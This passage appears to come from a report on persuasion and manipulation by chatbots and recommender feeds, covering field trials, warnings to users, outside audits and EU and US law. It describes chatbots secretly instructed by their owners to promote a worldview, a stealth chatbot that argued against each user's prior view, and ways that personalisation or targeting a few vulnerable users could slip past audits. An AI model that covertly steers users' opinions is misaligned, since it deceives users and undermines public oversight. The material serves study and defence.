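Attempts to change worldviews also have a stronger claim to protection than attempts to sell things, because people ought to argue about justice and religion. A society that allowed only commercial persuasion would be protecting the less important kind. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith criticized advertising, comparing its targets to a man "assailed by demons" that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising seldom undermines anyone's autonomy, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

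The field trials mostly support Phillips. An ad that pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000 leaves almost every viewer's autonomy intact. But the average effect doesn't show how the ad persuaded that one viewer. If it was a gambling ad and the system had learned to find people who can't stop gambling, the advertiser could be treating those people very badly even though the ad's average effect was tiny.

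### Scale and concentrated control

Suppose a company's chatbot argues for a policy openly and accurately, and shifts each user's opinion very slightly. Under any of these theories of manipulation, the chatbot has not manipulated any of those users, but the company may still have done something objectionable to the public as a whole.

Ordinary influences partly cancel out. If a million people each hear from a different friend, and each friend moves them one point up or down at random, the average opinion will typically shift by about 0.001 points. If one company moves all of them a tenth of a point in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.1 points, a hundred times as much, although each person has changed only a tenth as much. Hewitt and colleagues list this as one of the main worries about chatbots, because a widespread bias could change the balance of political support undemocratically.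 Any citizen would have grounds to object, including those who never use the product.

Concentrated control is also a concern, even if the owner never uses it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree when somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person treats them kindly. Users of a chatbot such as Grok did not choose the people who can change its instructions, but they depend on those people's restraint.

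Newspaper owners and state broadcasters have long had similar power, so the difference is partly one of degree. But rivals can read a newspaper and answer it, whereas a chatbot's arguments appear in millions of separate conversations. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that companies that personalise their messages may be unable to keep track of all the versions themselves.

Competition between companies may not solve the problem. In the DeliberationBench experiment, six models from six different companies had such similar effects on opinion that the researchers found no significant overall difference between them. If that holds more widely, several competing chatbots could shift public opinion in the same direction without any owner planning it.

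## Safeguards and legal limits

Engineers can change what a feed or chatbot optimises, users can learn to resist its influence, outsiders can test it and lawmakers can restrict it. Researchers have run trials, most of them short, of warnings and new ranking methods. They have much less evidence about the effects of the laws, several of which are recent.

### Ranking by what people say they want

One safeguard for chatbots is an instruction to use only accurate arguments, which removed most of GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories. A feed mostly shows other people's content, so engineers have to change how they rank it instead. Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing recommender systems for shifting users' preferences, but they tested this only on simulated users. A simpler change is to ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers.

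Those answers can differ sharply from what an engagement system would choose. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults curated for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. The curated feeds had even less in common with the engagement feed than random feeds did. They exposed people to opposing political views to a similar degree, so ranking by stated wishes need not create an echo chamber.

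Finding out what people want may take a conversation rather than a page of settings. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about people's wishes. Of the participants, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

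*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that reorders a person's X feed by the values they rate highest on a questionnaire. A company could add the method to an existing algorithm, but it can't bring back posts that the engagement ranking has already left out. One experiment tested whether people notice the change by asking 141 of them which of two feeds contained more content reflecting a given value. It didn't test whether the change affects them.

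These studies compared feeds but didn't measure how the feeds affected opinion. The best evidence on those effects is the reranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile posts down the feed made people about two points warmer towards the other party. Ranking by users' stated wishes doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences, because a feed may already have shaped those wishes.

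### Switching personalised ranking off

China's rules require platforms to let users turn off personalised ranking, which can give users more direct control. In the field experiments on X and Facebook, replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

One possible reason is that people keep following the accounts that the ranked feed led them to follow. A tool that listed the accounts an algorithm had introduced, and offered to remove them, might undo more of the influence. Defaults also matter, since most participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed even though the alternative was available to all of them.

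### Warnings and lessons

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with GPT-4.1 about housing or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

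The warning reduced the change in people's answers by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no clear extra protection.

The reduction looks smaller, at about a quarter, when measured in points. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, and the warning removed about 2.1 of those points. The two calculations weight topics differently, depending on how far people moved on them. The true share could be larger than a quarter, because some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

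The result is still more encouraging than that of the sponsored-book trial, in which a warning and labels barely changed what people chose. People may defend a political opinion more readily than a weak preference between two novels.

Warnings can also stop people from accepting accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, which was told to remain truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

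This version reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People given this version wrote more than the control group and argued harder, so they were still paying attention. They also came to trust AI chatbots slightly less in general. A politician could therefore make supporters less likely to accept an unwelcome correction by calling the chatbot biased, whether or not it is.

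Longer lessons may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise, in which people play a language model in training, made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. Neither their self-rated AI literacy nor their trust in AI explained the effect, so it is unclear what they learned that protected them. A general drop in persuasion also doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which would be the ideal result. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions right after a single conversation, but people who saw the same warning every day might stop reading it.

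### Testing for steering from outside

An audit can detect influence that users don't notice. Suppose auditors suspect that a chatbot's owner has instructed it to promote a basic income. They could write a few hundred everyday requests, such as one for help comparing two jobs, and send them from new accounts every week. Chatbots vary their answers, so the auditors would send each request several times. A language model could then record how often the answers mentioned a basic income and whether they were for or against it. A sudden rise in mentions would suggest that somebody had changed the model or its instructions.

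This takes far less data than measuring the effect on people. In the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary chatbot did so in 1% (an assumed figure), the earlier formula for click-through rates gives

n = 7.84 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.034 × 0.966] / 0.024² ≈ 580

so auditors would need about 580 conversations before the change and 580 after it. Detecting the stealth chatbot's effect on opinions would take about 27,200 people.

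Personalisation makes steering harder to find. The stealth chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought, so arguments for and against a basic income could cancel out in an audit that measured only the average slant. New accounts also lack the history that a personalised system responds to. A chatbot might steer only a few people, like the vulnerable 2% of users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If auditors copied 100 users at random, there would be a 13% chance that none of them was vulnerable. If one or two were, their results might barely change the average.

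Auditors could instead ask real users to donate their conversations, much as participants in the X experiment shared their feeds through a browser extension. But volunteers may not be typical users, and they give up some privacy. Even if auditors found a clear change in the answers, they wouldn't know the reason, since a routine update can also alter a chatbot's opinions. The company has the complete logs and knows what it changed, which is an argument for making companies do some of the testing themselves.

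### European duties on large platforms

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to civic discourse and elections, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

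The Act also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling for each recommender system (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) adds that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling.

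On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok's recommender could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is preliminary, so TikTok can still contest it. The Commission had also made a preliminary finding in February about the app's addictive design. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false", and reports a possible fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover.

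Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points to a gap in TikTok's own risk report. TikTok uses software to break up runs of similar permitted videos, but it doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence that its safeguards work, it cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed, which doesn't measure how many permitted videos on the same theme a person sees in a row. A platform could leave the same gap when assessing political influence if it counted the false posts it deleted but didn't test whether its ranking changed anyone's views.

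### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment. The text of Article 5(1)(a) on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains four tests, all of which a system must meet:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
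2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only when there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. An explanatory passage of the Act (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes significant harm mainly as harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests.

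The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation covers companies that supply AI systems and those that use them professionally. Under the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. A system that complies with the ban may still break consumer or data protection law.

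### Political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and show who paid for them. Online, advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them using personal data, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that removing these ads will have little effect on attitudes. Unpaid political posts remain, and the platforms still rank them.

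### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that other laws cover.

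Article 17 would require companies to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this includes features whose designers could reasonably have foreseen the effect, so a regulator would not need to prove intent. Chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking would also need an off switch, according to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese news report on the draft.

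In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting consumers opt in. Experience with X's ranked feed suggests that the default would matter a great deal.

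The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could also describe reading a gripping novel. This objection is strongest against the word "addictive", because a rule that lets people turn off autoplay can be justified even if nobody is addicted to it.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would protect people mainly as consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even if no money changes hands. That would help a regulator act against a feed that tricks a user into staying for another hour, but it would be much less useful against a feed that only changed the user's view of immigration.

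### The United States

The United States appears to have no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban, and its constitutional protection of free speech would make one hard to write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises free speech when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior.

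The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised a chatbot as neutral but secretly instructed it to promote a cause. California bans misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A chatbot that says it is an AI complies with that law even if it has hidden instructions.

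Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for the design of their feeds. In March 2026, 张 reports, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded $6 million. The case concerned mental health rather than opinions. President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which DiGiuseppe and Robison mention, addresses political bias, but it governs the AI that federal agencies buy, not the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

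### How the rules apply to two cases

The table applies these rules to an engagement feed that shifts opinion by accident, as X's feed may have done, and to a chatbot whose owner has secretly told it to promote a worldview using accurate arguments. No court has ruled on either case, so the entries are interpretations.

| Rule | Feed that shifts opinion by accident | Chatbot secretly told to promote a worldview |
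|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Probably outside, with no purposeful technique and no clear harm | Secrecy may count as deception, but significant harm is hard to show |
| Digital Services Act | Covered on the largest platforms, which must assess and reduce the risk | Covered only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine |
| EU political advertising rules | Outside, unless the posts are ads | Possibly covered if designed to influence a vote or a law |
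| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Off switch for features that encourage excessive use | Off switch if it simulates a relationship to keep people talking |
| US law | Constitutional protection unsettled | Probably protected speech, unless the company lied about it |

The Digital Services Act fits the feed best because it applies whether or not anybody intended the shift. It requires the platform to look for the risk and respond to it, but doesn't forbid the shift. Finding an effect of 0.12 SD takes a randomised experiment, so a company that never ran one could honestly report that it had seen no sign of a problem. A smaller platform would not have to assess the risk at all.

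The main obstacle to applying the ban to the chatbot is the test of significant harm. Ana may well have made a less informed decision if she changed her vote because of arguments that somebody had secretly chosen for her. But supporting a basic income doesn't damage her health or her finances. The ban would be much easier to apply if the chatbot had persuaded her to give her savings to a movement or stop taking her medicine. A worldview could spread without meeting the test if its followers didn't have to do anything so drastic.

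The political advertising rules don't require harm, and they can cover campaigns an organisation runs itself as well as those it pays others to run. They would be a better fit for a chatbot that promoted a basic income before a vote on it than for one that spent years making its users more religious or more suspicious of government.

An owner's deliberate purpose brings a system closer to the AI Act's ban in the EU, but in the United States it may strengthen the owner's claim to constitutional protection, because it makes the output look more like the owner's own speech. A feed that merely follows its users' clicks may have a weaker claim to that protection.
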